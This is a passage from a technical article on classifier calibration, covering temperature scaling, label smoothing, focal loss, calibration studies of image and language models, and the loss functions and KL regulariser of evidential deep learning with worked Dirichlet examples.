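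Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on new noise images fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and the test error did not increase. Average confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.76, so the network had learned to recognise noise but not unfamiliar objects.

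### Temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss

Temperature scaling corrects a network after training. The first step is to run the finished network on labelled examples that it did not train on and record the logits. The second is to choose a single number $T$, the temperature, that minimises cross-entropy on those examples when it divides every logit:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j / T}}$$

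Logits of (6, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.995 at $T = 1$, 0.91 at $T = 2$ and 0.79 at $T = 3$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The temperature is fitted with the same cross-entropy loss that made the network overconfident, but the held-out examples include mistakes, and the loss is high for confident mistakes. On training examples that the network already classifies correctly, the best temperature would be as close to zero as possible.

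Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that learns a full matrix of weights raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it overfitted the small validation set. Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, an older method for two classes that multiplies the logit by one learned number and adds another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a finished model. Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling doesn't help far from the training data. At $T = 2$, a ReLU network reaches the same confidence at about twice the distance.

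Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the training labels. It moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the probability from the correct class to all classes equally, then applies ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( (1 - \epsilon)\, y_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K} \right) \log p_k$$

With three classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the label for a fox becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The loss is smallest when the prediction equals this label, which happens when the fox logit exceeds each of the others by 3.33. A larger gap increases the loss, from 0.29 at that point to 0.46 at (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) explains that the formula is equivalent to cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the uniform prediction to the model's prediction. Both predictions are single vectors of class probabilities,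 so the penalty does not measure spread over possible predictions.

Focal loss keeps the original labels but gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - p_c)^{\gamma} \log p_c$$

Focal loss with $\gamma = 0$ is cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, raising the margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by only 0.0000003, compared with 0.0067 under cross-entropy, so there is almost no pressure on the logits to grow further. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains the effect through entropy. For $\gamma \geq 1$, the factor $(1 - p_c)^\gamma$ is at least $1 - \gamma p_c$, so focal loss is at least as large as cross-entropy minus $\gamma$ times $-p_c \log p_c$, the correct class's term in the entropy of the prediction. Focal loss thus favours less confident predictions, although for a single label it is still smallest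 at $p_c = 1$. It therefore slows the growth of the logits but, unlike label smoothing, does not give them a finite target.

Neither label smoothing nor focal loss is proper, so even with unlimited data, a flexible network trained with either one would generally not learn the true probabilities. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), label smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would lead the network to predict about 0.75 for the first class. With two classes and a true probability of 0.8 for one of them, focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ would lead it to predict about 0.63 for that class. These losses improve calibration when this downward bias roughly offsets the overconfidence due to finite data, but they can overshoot and make the network underconfident.

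Temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss change the mean prediction but don't provide a measure of its spread. The logits that correspond to Dir(8, 1, 1) and Dir(80, 10, 10) differ only by a constant, so a temperature of 2 changes the mean prediction from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.59, 0.21, 0.21) in both cases. Label smoothing and focal loss also depend only on the softmax probabilities, which are the same for both Dirichlets. Comparing the softmax scores of several separately trained networks does provide information about the spread.

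### Newer image models

Later image models did not all follow the 2017 trend. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

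The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences. One older-style convolutional network had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as expected from logit growth. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture matters a great deal, though their study compares existing model families that differ in several ways.

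Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from uniform underconfidence.

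Heavy regularisation in recent training recipes may explain the underconfidence, since methods such as label smoothing train models towards confidences below the true probability, but Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

They also tested the models on images with blur, noise and other corruption at five levels of severity. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the older models became more overconfident, while the newer ones, which had been underconfident, became better calibrated. A temperature fitted on clean images then made calibration worse. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were older or newer, so conclusions from ImageNet may not hold for other kinds of images.

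### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words and word fragments) in its vocabulary. Pretraining uses cross-entropy to teach it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model is usually well calibrated at this stage. One likely reason is that the text is too large to memorise fully and similar passages continue in different ways, so the logits cannot grow without causing mistakes that sharply increase the loss.

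Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured what this does to calibration in six models whose weights are public. They used MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and read each model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. They tested each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the same plain prompt, and after fine-tuning with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The ECE, here computed over all four options, was:

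| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average with fine-tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. Fine-tuning caused most of the damage to calibration in the Qwen and Gemma models, but in the two Llama models the template caused about as much. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own reply than when it came from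 the user.

Training on human preferences may explain part of the overconfidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute it to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a calibrated model would split its probability between the two about 70/30, but preference training pushes nearly all of it to the preferred answer. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

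Direct preference optimisation, a common method, minimises a two-class cross-entropy on pairs of answers. Widening the gap between the two answers' scores still lowers the loss after the model ranks every training pair correctly, which favours logit growth.

Xiao and colleagues tested four preference-trained models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose these models because their calibration was poor, so the figures are not typical. The models' ECE was 14–20% on a mixture of general and medical questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 6–11%, and label smoothing to 10–19%. Xiao and colleagues' own method reduced it to 2–7% by fine-tuning each model on 3,000 questions, using ordinary cross-entropy on the letter of the correct answer.

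*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that standard supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy can significantly degrade calibration. Earlier studies suggest that this happens because fine-tuning makes the model's internal features less diverse. Other researchers have fine-tuned language models with evidential losses, which also address the spread of the predicted distribution.

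In the most extreme example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images from the VQAv2 benchmark with an average confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6% (*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). All its answers fell in the top confidence bin, so its confidence could not help anyone find the wrong ones. Part of this overconfidence may come from how the study combined the token probabilities in a short answer.

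Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. A stated confidence is generated text, so it can differ from the token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

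Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. The model's average confidence that its guess was within one year was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, its average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

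Michael and colleagues explain this hard-easy effect, which psychologists had already found in people, by noting that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model can therefore look overconfident on one benchmark and underconfident on another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy test, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the other models. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most vision-language models overstated their confidence, but that o3 was well calibrated on every task tested. These models are older than today's best, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

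Cross-entropy can also correct a language model's confidence if the targets are measured rates of correct answers instead of single labels. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to predict whether they have enough information to answer a question. For each question and set of evidence, they sampled several answers from a frozen copy of the model and used the fraction that were correct as the target for a two-class cross-entropy loss. If three answers out of four are correct, the loss is smallest at a confidence of 0.75, and raising the logit beyond that point increases the loss.

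On hospital records, where a model had to choose among four abdominal diseases, the method lowered the Brier score of Kimi K2.6, a large model with public weights, from 0.219 to 0.105. Platt scaling reached 0.124, so correcting the general level of confidence was enough for most of the improvement. But the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones stayed at 0.686 under Platt scaling, because rescaling one logit cannot change how the cases are ranked. Training on the measured success rates raised the AUROC to 0.844.

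## Losses that penalise the spread of the class probabilities

A loss can train the spread of a distribution over class probabilities only if its value changes when the spread does. Cross-entropy on the mean doesn't depend on the spread, because it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Sensoy and colleagues instead score every possible vector of class probabilities and then average the scores over the Dirichlet distribution. For a given mean prediction, the resulting loss is higher when the distribution is wider.

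### From network outputs to Dirichlet parameters

The network is an ordinary classifier with softmax replaced by a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU. Applying this function to the final layer's outputs gives one evidence value per class, and adding one to each gives the Dirichlet parameters.

Suppose the final layer outputs (7, −2, −0.5) for a photograph. ReLU turns this into evidence of (7, 0, 0), and the parameters are (8, 1, 1). The mean prediction is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the vacuity is 0.3. Softmax would give the first class, fox, a probability of 0.999, because it turns the gap of 7.5 between the two largest outputs into a probability ratio of about 1,800.

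Sensoy and colleagues also interpret the evidence using subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with opinions that may include "I don't know". An opinion assigns part of one unit of belief to the classes and leaves the rest unassigned. The belief in class $k$ is $e_k/S$, and the unassigned part is called the vacuity. For Dir(8, 1, 1), the belief in fox is 0.7 and the vacuity is 0.3. Sharing the vacuity equally among the three classes gives the mean prediction, which is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 for fox.

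All this takes a single pass through one network. The remaining choice is the loss. Sensoy and colleagues considered cross-entropy on the mean, which leaves $S$ undetermined, and two losses that average over the Dirichlet. They describe the difference as one between a Bayes classifier, which predicts with the average of the class probabilities, and a Gibbs classifier, which predicts with one randomly drawn probability vector. An expected loss is the Gibbs classifier's average loss, which is higher than the loss of the averaged prediction.

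### Expected squared error

For one class, the squared distance between the label $y_k$ and a drawn probability $p_k$ expands around the mean $m_k$:

$$(y_k - p_k)^2 = (y_k - m_k)^2 - 2(y_k - m_k)(p_k - m_k) + (p_k - m_k)^2$$

The draws average to $m_k$, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to the variance of $p_k$. Adding up the classes and inserting the Dirichlet variance gives the expected squared error:

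$$L_{\text{ESE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (y_k - m_k)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k(1 - m_k)}{S + 1}$$

The first sum is the Brier score of the mean prediction, and the second is the spread. For a fox photograph, Dir(8, 1, 1) has a Brier score of 0.060 and a spread of 0.34/11 = 0.031, for a total of 0.091. Dir(80, 10, 10) has the same Brier score but a spread of 0.34/101 = 0.003, for a total of 0.063.

### Expected cross-entropy

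The expected cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the draws, where $c$ is the correct class. The ratio of normalising constants that gives the mean of $p_c$ also gives the mean of any power of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_c^{\,t}] = \frac{\Gamma(S)\,\Gamma(\alpha_c + t)}{\Gamma(S + t)\,\Gamma(\alpha_c)}$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 0$ leaves the mean of $\log p_c$ on the left. On the right it leaves a difference of two values of the digamma function $\psi$, which is the derivative of $\log \Gamma$. With the sign reversed,

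$$L_{\text{ECE}} = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_c)$$

The subscript here stands for expected cross-entropy, not expected calibration error. For large $t$, $\psi(t)$ is close to $\log t$, so the loss is close to cross-entropy on the mean, $\log S - \log \alpha_c$. When the parameters are whole numbers, the loss is the sum of the reciprocals from $1/\alpha_c$ to $1/(S-1)$. If the first class is correct, the loss is 1/8 + 1/9 = 0.236 for Dir(8, 1, 1) and 1/80 + 1/81 + … + 1/99 = 0.224 for Dir(80, 10, 10).

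The table adds the case where the photograph shows a wolf, so the prediction is wrong. The last column gives the value each loss approaches as $S$ grows without limit while the mean stays at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| Correct class and loss | Dir(8, 1, 1) | Dir(80, 10, 10) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, expected squared error | 0.091 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Fox, expected cross-entropy | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
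| Wolf, expected squared error | 1.491 | 1.463 | 1.460 |
| Wolf, expected cross-entropy | 2.829 | 2.348 | 2.303 |

Penalising spread does not by itself make a model express doubt, because the more concentrated distribution has the lower loss in every row, including the two in which the prediction is wrong. Seven fox photographs justify no more certainty than Dir(8, 1, 1), but a network that outputs Dir(80, 10, 10) has a lower loss whatever the label is.

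### Why spread always raises the loss

By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Both $-\log p$ and the squared distance are convex, so the expected loss is never smaller than the loss of the mean prediction.

For a given mean probability of the correct class, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when that probability does not vary. If two equally likely vectors put the probability of fox at 0.9 and 0.7, their losses on a fox photograph are 0.105 and 0.357, which average 0.231. A distribution with all its weight on the mean, 0.8, has a loss of 0.223. If instead 80% of the draws put the probability of fox at 1 and the rest put it at 0, the mean is still 0.8 but the expected cross-entropy is infinite.

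For squared error, the gap between the expected loss and the loss of the mean is exactly the spread. For cross-entropy it is approximately half the curvature of the logarithm at the mean times the variance of $p_c$, which works out as

$$\frac{1 - m_c}{2\, m_c\, (S + 1)}$$

This gives 0.0114 for Dir(8, 1, 1), where the true gap is 0.0130, and 0.0012 for Dir(80, 10, 10), where the true gap is 0.0013.

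Even when photographs are ambiguous, concentrating the Dirichlet distribution more tightly around the same mean lowers the expected squared error. Suppose a network can't tell a group of photographs apart, and 80% of them show foxes, 10% dogs and 10% wolves. The average expected squared error over the group is 0.371 if the network outputs Dir(8, 1, 1) for all of them, 0.343 if it outputs Dir(80, 10, 10), and 0.340 in the limit of infinite concentration. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved that losses of this kind are smallest for a distribution concentrated on a single point.

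The penalty can also distort the mean, because the variance $m_k(1 - m_k)/(S+1)$ shrinks as $m_k$ moves towards 0 or 1. For the same group of photographs, with $S$ held at 20, the mean that minimises the average loss is (0.823, 0.088, 0.088) instead of the true (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The distortion is small for concentrated predictions. At $S = 100$, the mean probability for fox that minimises the loss is 0.805.

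### How quickly the penalty fades

The penalty on spread becomes negligible as the evidence grows. Hayta and colleagues proved this in May 2026 for a broad class of losses. If the curvature of the loss is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}[L(p, y)] = L(m, y) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{S + 1}\right)$$

so the gap is at most a constant divided by $S + 1$.

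The proof expands the loss around the mean prediction. The first-order term averages to zero because the draws average to the mean. The second-order term is half the curvature times the variances and covariances of the class probabilities, and for a Dirichlet these all contain a factor of $1/(S+1)$. The remainder is at most a constant times the cube of the distance between a draw and the mean. No two probability vectors are more than 2 apart, so the cube is at most twice the square, and the average of the square also contains this factor. For squared error, the curvature is constant, the remainder is zero, and the second-order term is the spread.

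Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition, because the curvature of $-\log p_c$ is $1/p_c^2$, which grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches zero. Hayta and colleagues prove a separate result for it, in which the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{\alpha_c} = \frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m_c}\right)$$

If the mean probability of the correct class stays above some fixed positive number $\delta$, the gap is at most $(1 + 1/\delta)/S$ and shrinks at the same rate as before. The bound is loose. For a fox photograph and Dir(8, 1, 1), it is 0.225, while the true gap is 0.013.

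The condition on $m_c$ excludes some real cases. Suppose a network finds no evidence for the correct class, so that $\alpha_c = 1$, and accumulates evidence for a wrong one. The expected cross-entropy is then $\psi(S) - \psi(1)$ and the cross-entropy on the mean is $\log S$. The gap between them is 0.572 at $S = 100$ and approaches 0.577 as $S$ grows. Users would most want the loss to respond to misplaced certainty in confident mistakes like these, but the gap is almost constant, so it does little to discourage further evidence for the wrong class.

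For losses that have kinks, such as the absolute difference, Hayta and colleagues prove only the slower rate $1/\sqrt{S+1}$.

They take the theorem as grounds for replacing expected losses with the simpler loss of the mean, and the two performed about equally well on recordings of spoken commands. The theorem also implies a problem for reading uncertainty from $S$. With the mean fixed at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), raising $S$ from 10 to 100 lowers the expected squared error by 0.028, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.003. Once the total concentration $S$ exceeds a few hundred, the expected loss constrains it almost as little as cross-entropy on the mean does. The final value of $S$ in a trained network therefore probably depends a good deal on when training stops, how the output layer works and which other penalties apply.

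### The case for keeping the variance term

Sensoy and colleagues chose expected squared error because the two cross-entropy losses produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results in their experiments. They left the theoretical explanation to later work.

Part of the explanation may be that cross-entropy keeps falling noticeably for longer than expected squared error as evidence grows. With three classes and all the evidence on the correct one, doubling the evidence from Dir(98, 1, 1) to Dir(195, 1, 1) lowers either version of cross-entropy by about 0.010 and the expected squared error by 0.0007, so the reduction in cross-entropy is about fourteen times as large.

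They support their choice with three propositions about expected squared error, all for Dirichlet parameters of at least one:

- For every class, the variance is smaller than the squared error of the mean. Sensoy and colleagues conclude that the loss gives priority to fitting the data.
- Adding evidence for the correct class lowers the error of the mean, and removing it raises the error. Going from Dir(8, 1, 1) to Dir(18, 1, 1) on a fox photograph lowers the error from 0.060 to 0.015.
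- Removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most also lowers the error. Going from Dir(8, 6, 1) to Dir(8, 1, 1) lowers it from 0.382 to 0.060.

The last two concern only the error and would also hold for a loss without the variance term, so only the first supports keeping that term. According to Sensoy and colleagues, the loss rewards a smaller variance only if the extra evidence that reduces it also improves the fit.

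The formula doesn't support this. Dir(80, 10, 10) and Dir(8, 1, 1) have the same mean, so they fit a fox photograph equally well, but Dir(80, 10, 10) has a lower loss. The loss can even fall while the fit gets worse. Dir(78, 11, 11) gives fox a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.80, which raises the error from 0.060 to 0.073, but its expected squared error is 0.076, compared with 0.091 for Dir(8, 1, 1). The variance is smaller than the error for both distributions, but it falls by more than the error rises.

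Sensoy and colleagues compare the behaviour of their loss to learned loss attenuation, a name they take from Kendall and Gal's 2017 work on regression, where a network predicts a number. There the network outputs a prediction $\mu$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is

$$\frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

This loss divides the squared error by the variance, so a network that can't predict an example well can lower its loss by predicting a large variance. If the squared error is 4, the loss is 2.0 at a variance of 1 and 1.19 at a variance of 4. The expected squared error adds the variance to the squared error, so a larger variance with the same mean always increases the loss.

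Something like attenuation does occur, but through the mean. Consider a photograph of a wolf that the network has taken for a fox:

| Output | Error of the mean | Spread | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(8, 1, 1) | 1.460 | 0.031 | 1.491 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Dir(100, 100, 100) | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.669 |

Removing the misleading evidence for fox nearly halves the loss, even though the spread rises, because the mean moves from a confident wrong prediction to equal probabilities. Dir(1, 1, 1) represents having no evidence, but Dir(100, 100, 100), which expresses near-certainty that the three classes are equally likely, has an even lower loss. Expected squared error can train a network to spread its mean prediction over the classes, but it doesn't favour the distribution that represents no evidence.

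In a real network, removing misleading evidence is also harder than changing three numbers. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circular pattern that a network may learn to treat as evidence for the digit zero, although a six can contain it too. If the training data has few such sixes, reducing the evidence from the pattern may raise the loss on the many zeros by more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the misleading evidence stays. They therefore add a KL regulariser, a separate penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

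### The case for removing it

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, argue that the variance term should go. As the variance approaches zero, the Dirichlet becomes an infinitely narrow spike at one vector of class probabilities. The term therefore "keeps requiring an infinite amount of evidence of the target class", which they expect to worsen overconfidence. A spike also says no more than an ordinary vector of class probabilities, so the model loses the extra information that was the reason for predicting a Dirichlet. Their loss keeps only the squared error of the mean:

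$$L_{\text{R-EDL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (y_k - m_k)^2$$

R-EDL also converts evidence into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution differently. If there are 100 classes and the network outputs evidence of 100 for one class and none for the others, adding one to every evidence value gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5. Chen, Gao and Xu consider this counter-intuitive and add an adjustable number $\lambda$ instead. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability is 100.1/110, or 0.91.

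Removing the variance term doesn't remove the demand for infinite evidence, however. Every training photograph has a label that puts all the probability on one class, and the mean reaches that label only in the limit of infinite evidence. If all the evidence is on the correct class, the error of the mean is

$$\frac{K(K-1)\lambda^2}{S^2}$$

which keeps falling as $S$ grows. The two losses differ in kind only when the mean settles somewhere between the classes, as it does for photographs the network can't tell apart. Then the squared error of the mean is indifferent to $S$, while the variance term continues to favour a larger one.

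By the same calculation, the ratio of the variance to the error approaches $2/(K\lambda)$ for large $S$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, the variance never exceeds a fifth of the error as long as all the evidence is on the correct class, so dropping it should make little difference there. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance approaches twice the error. The proposition that the variance is always smaller than the error no longer holds, because it requires parameters of at least one. Chen, Gao and Xu therefore had a stronger reason to drop the term after changing $\lambda$.

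### What the ablations found

An ablation changes one component of a method at a time to measure its contribution. Chen, Gao and Xu mainly measure how well the uncertainty score separates familiar images from unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is 100% if every familiar image ranks above every unfamiliar one. The AUPR of a random ranking depends on the proportion of familiar images in the test, whereas its AUROC does not.

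For R-EDL, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar inputs. They also ran a few-shot test, in which a layer on top of a pretrained network learns ten classes from five images each and the unfamiliar inputs are photographs of birds. The table shows the results with vacuity as the uncertainty score:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Few-shot test |
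|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 83.55 | 79.12 | 84.18 | 76.28 |
| Without the variance term, $\lambda = 1$ | 88.53 | 83.24 | 86.95 | 82.89 |
| With the variance term, $\lambda$ tuned | 90.03 | 84.04 | 87.59 | 82.25 |
| Without the variance term, $\lambda$ tuned | 90.09 | 85.00 | 87.73 | 83.37 |

Dropping the variance term appears to gain 4.1 points on house numbers between the first two rows. Between the last two, it gains 1.0 point on house numbers and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, both smaller than the variation between training runs. In the few-shot test it gains 1.1 points, averaged over 10,000 small tasks with a reported uncertainty of 0.09, so this gain is very unlikely to be chance.

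The figures for the original method also look too low. When the same three researchers retrained it for a follow-up, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.48% instead of 83.55%. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, present a successor called Re-EDL, which drops the KL regulariser as well as the variance term. They tested every combination of the three changes with five training runs each, and averaged the AUPR over six sets of unfamiliar images. That gives four pairs of networks that differ only in the variance term:

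| $\lambda$ | KL regulariser | With the variance term | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 82.32 | 82.36 | +0.04 |
| tuned | yes | 83.75 | 83.73 | −0.02 |
| 1 | no | 84.50 | 85.12 | +0.62 |
| tuned | no | 84.48 | 85.46 | +0.98 |

With the KL regulariser in place, removing the variance term made no difference. Without the regulariser, the gain was less than one point, while individual scores typically varied by 0.8 to 1.8 points between runs. The gain also wasn't consistent across the six sets. In the last pair, the score rose by 2.6 points for house numbers and fell by 1.4 for Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. Removing the KL regulariser changed the average more, by about two points when $\lambda = 1$.

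The mathematical objection to the variance term is sound, but outside the few-shot test there is only weak support for the claim that it does much harm. One likely reason, visible in the formulas, is that the error of the mean already drives the evidence upwards on single-label data, and the variance term adds little to this effect.

The claim about overconfidence has even less support. Chen and colleagues report an expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 of 20.1% for the original method and 3.5% for R-EDL, but the two methods differ in both $\lambda$ and the variance term. Some of the original method's predictions must also have been underconfident. It was right 83.55% of the time, so if its confidence had been too high in every bin, its calibration error could not have exceeded 16.45%. A plausible cause is that the method adds one to the evidence for each of the ten classes, so a mean probability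 of 0.99 requires a total concentration of at least 900.

### Where Re-EDL's uncertainty comes from

Re-EDL has the best average detection score in these ablations, although its loss depends only on the mean prediction and has no regulariser to limit the evidence. Chen, Gao and Xu attribute its performance to the output layer. Adding the same constant to every output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Re-EDL instead applies softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU that grows no faster than its input, and then adds $\lambda$, so the mean prediction depends on the size of the outputs as well as the differences between them.

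They tested the two changes separately, with the squared error of the mean as the loss throughout:

| Output layer | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.30 |
| Softplus without $\lambda$ | 83.48 |
| Exponential with $\lambda$ | 82.39 |
| Softplus with $\lambda$ | 85.46 |

Accuracy stayed at about 90% in all four cases. Replacing the softmax output layer also raised the average AUPR from 80.33 to 84.56 when the loss was cross-entropy on the mean. Training was less accurate and less consistent with ReLU than with softplus. Accuracy averaged 83.6% with ReLU and varied by 6.1 points between runs, compared with 90.1% and 0.25 points with softplus. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative values, so a class with a negative output receives no training signal from that example.

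Adding $\lambda$ links the total concentration to the mean, which explains how a loss on the mean can produce a usable uncertainty score. If all the evidence is on one class with mean probability $m$, then

$$\text{vacuity} = \frac{K\lambda}{S} = \frac{K}{K - 1}(1 - m)$$

For Dir(8, 1, 1) this gives 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. In this situation vacuity is only rescaled confidence and ranks inputs in the same order.

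The measurements match the formula. R-EDL's KL regulariser keeps the evidence for wrong classes small, and its AUPR on house numbers was 85.00 with either vacuity or the highest mean probability as the score. Re-EDL allows evidence for several classes, and its AUPR was 89.94 with vacuity and 87.84 with the highest mean probability. Vacuity added information in Re-EDL, but the loss did not directly constrain it. It resulted from how the output layer turns evidence into probabilities, and training did not compare it with how much data the network had seen.

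## Regularisers that keep the model uncertain

The expected loss favours a large total concentration. The KL regulariser of Sensoy and colleagues counteracts this by penalising evidence for the wrong classes.

### The KL regulariser step by step

The first step removes the evidence for the correct class by setting its Dirichlet parameter back to one:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_k = y_k + (1 - y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

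For a fox photograph, Dir(8, 1, 1) becomes Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(80, 10, 10) becomes Dir(1, 10, 10). Any remaining evidence is for classes that the photograph does not show.

The second step measures how far the remaining distribution departs from the uniform one:

$$\text{KL}\left[\text{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\right] = \log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{S})}{\Gamma(K) \prod_k \Gamma(\tilde{\alpha}_k)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\tilde{\alpha}_k - 1)\left[\psi(\tilde{\alpha}_k) - \psi(\tilde{S})\right]$$

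Here $\tilde{S}$ is the sum of the $\tilde{\alpha}_k$, and $\Gamma$ and $\psi$ are the gamma and digamma functions. The penalty is zero for Dir(1, 1, 1), which is uniform, and 2.20 for Dir(1, 10, 10).

The third step multiplies the penalty by a weight and adds it to the expected squared error. The weight is $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where $t$ counts epochs (full passes through the training data), so it rises from 0.1 in the first epoch to 1 in the tenth and stays there. At full weight the fox and wolf examples come out as follows:

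| Photograph and output | Expected squared error | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, Dir(8, 1, 1) | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Fox, Dir(80, 10, 10) | 0.063 | 2.20 | 2.26 |
| Wolf, Dir(8, 1, 1) | 1.491 | 1.93 | 3.42 |
| Wolf, Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.833 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Wolf, Dir(100, 100, 100) | 0.669 | 5.54 | 6.21 |

At any weight above about 0.0125, which the schedule passes in the first epoch, the penalty reverses the ranking that favoured Dir(80, 10, 10) on the fox photograph. It also gives Dir(1, 1, 1), the distribution with no evidence, the lowest loss of the three outputs for a misclassified wolf.

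Sensoy and colleagues leave the correct class out of the penalty because evidence for it improves the fit, and they want to penalise only evidence that doesn't. They raise the penalty's weight gradually because an untrained network gets most photographs wrong. A full penalty from the start could drive the evidence for those photographs to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

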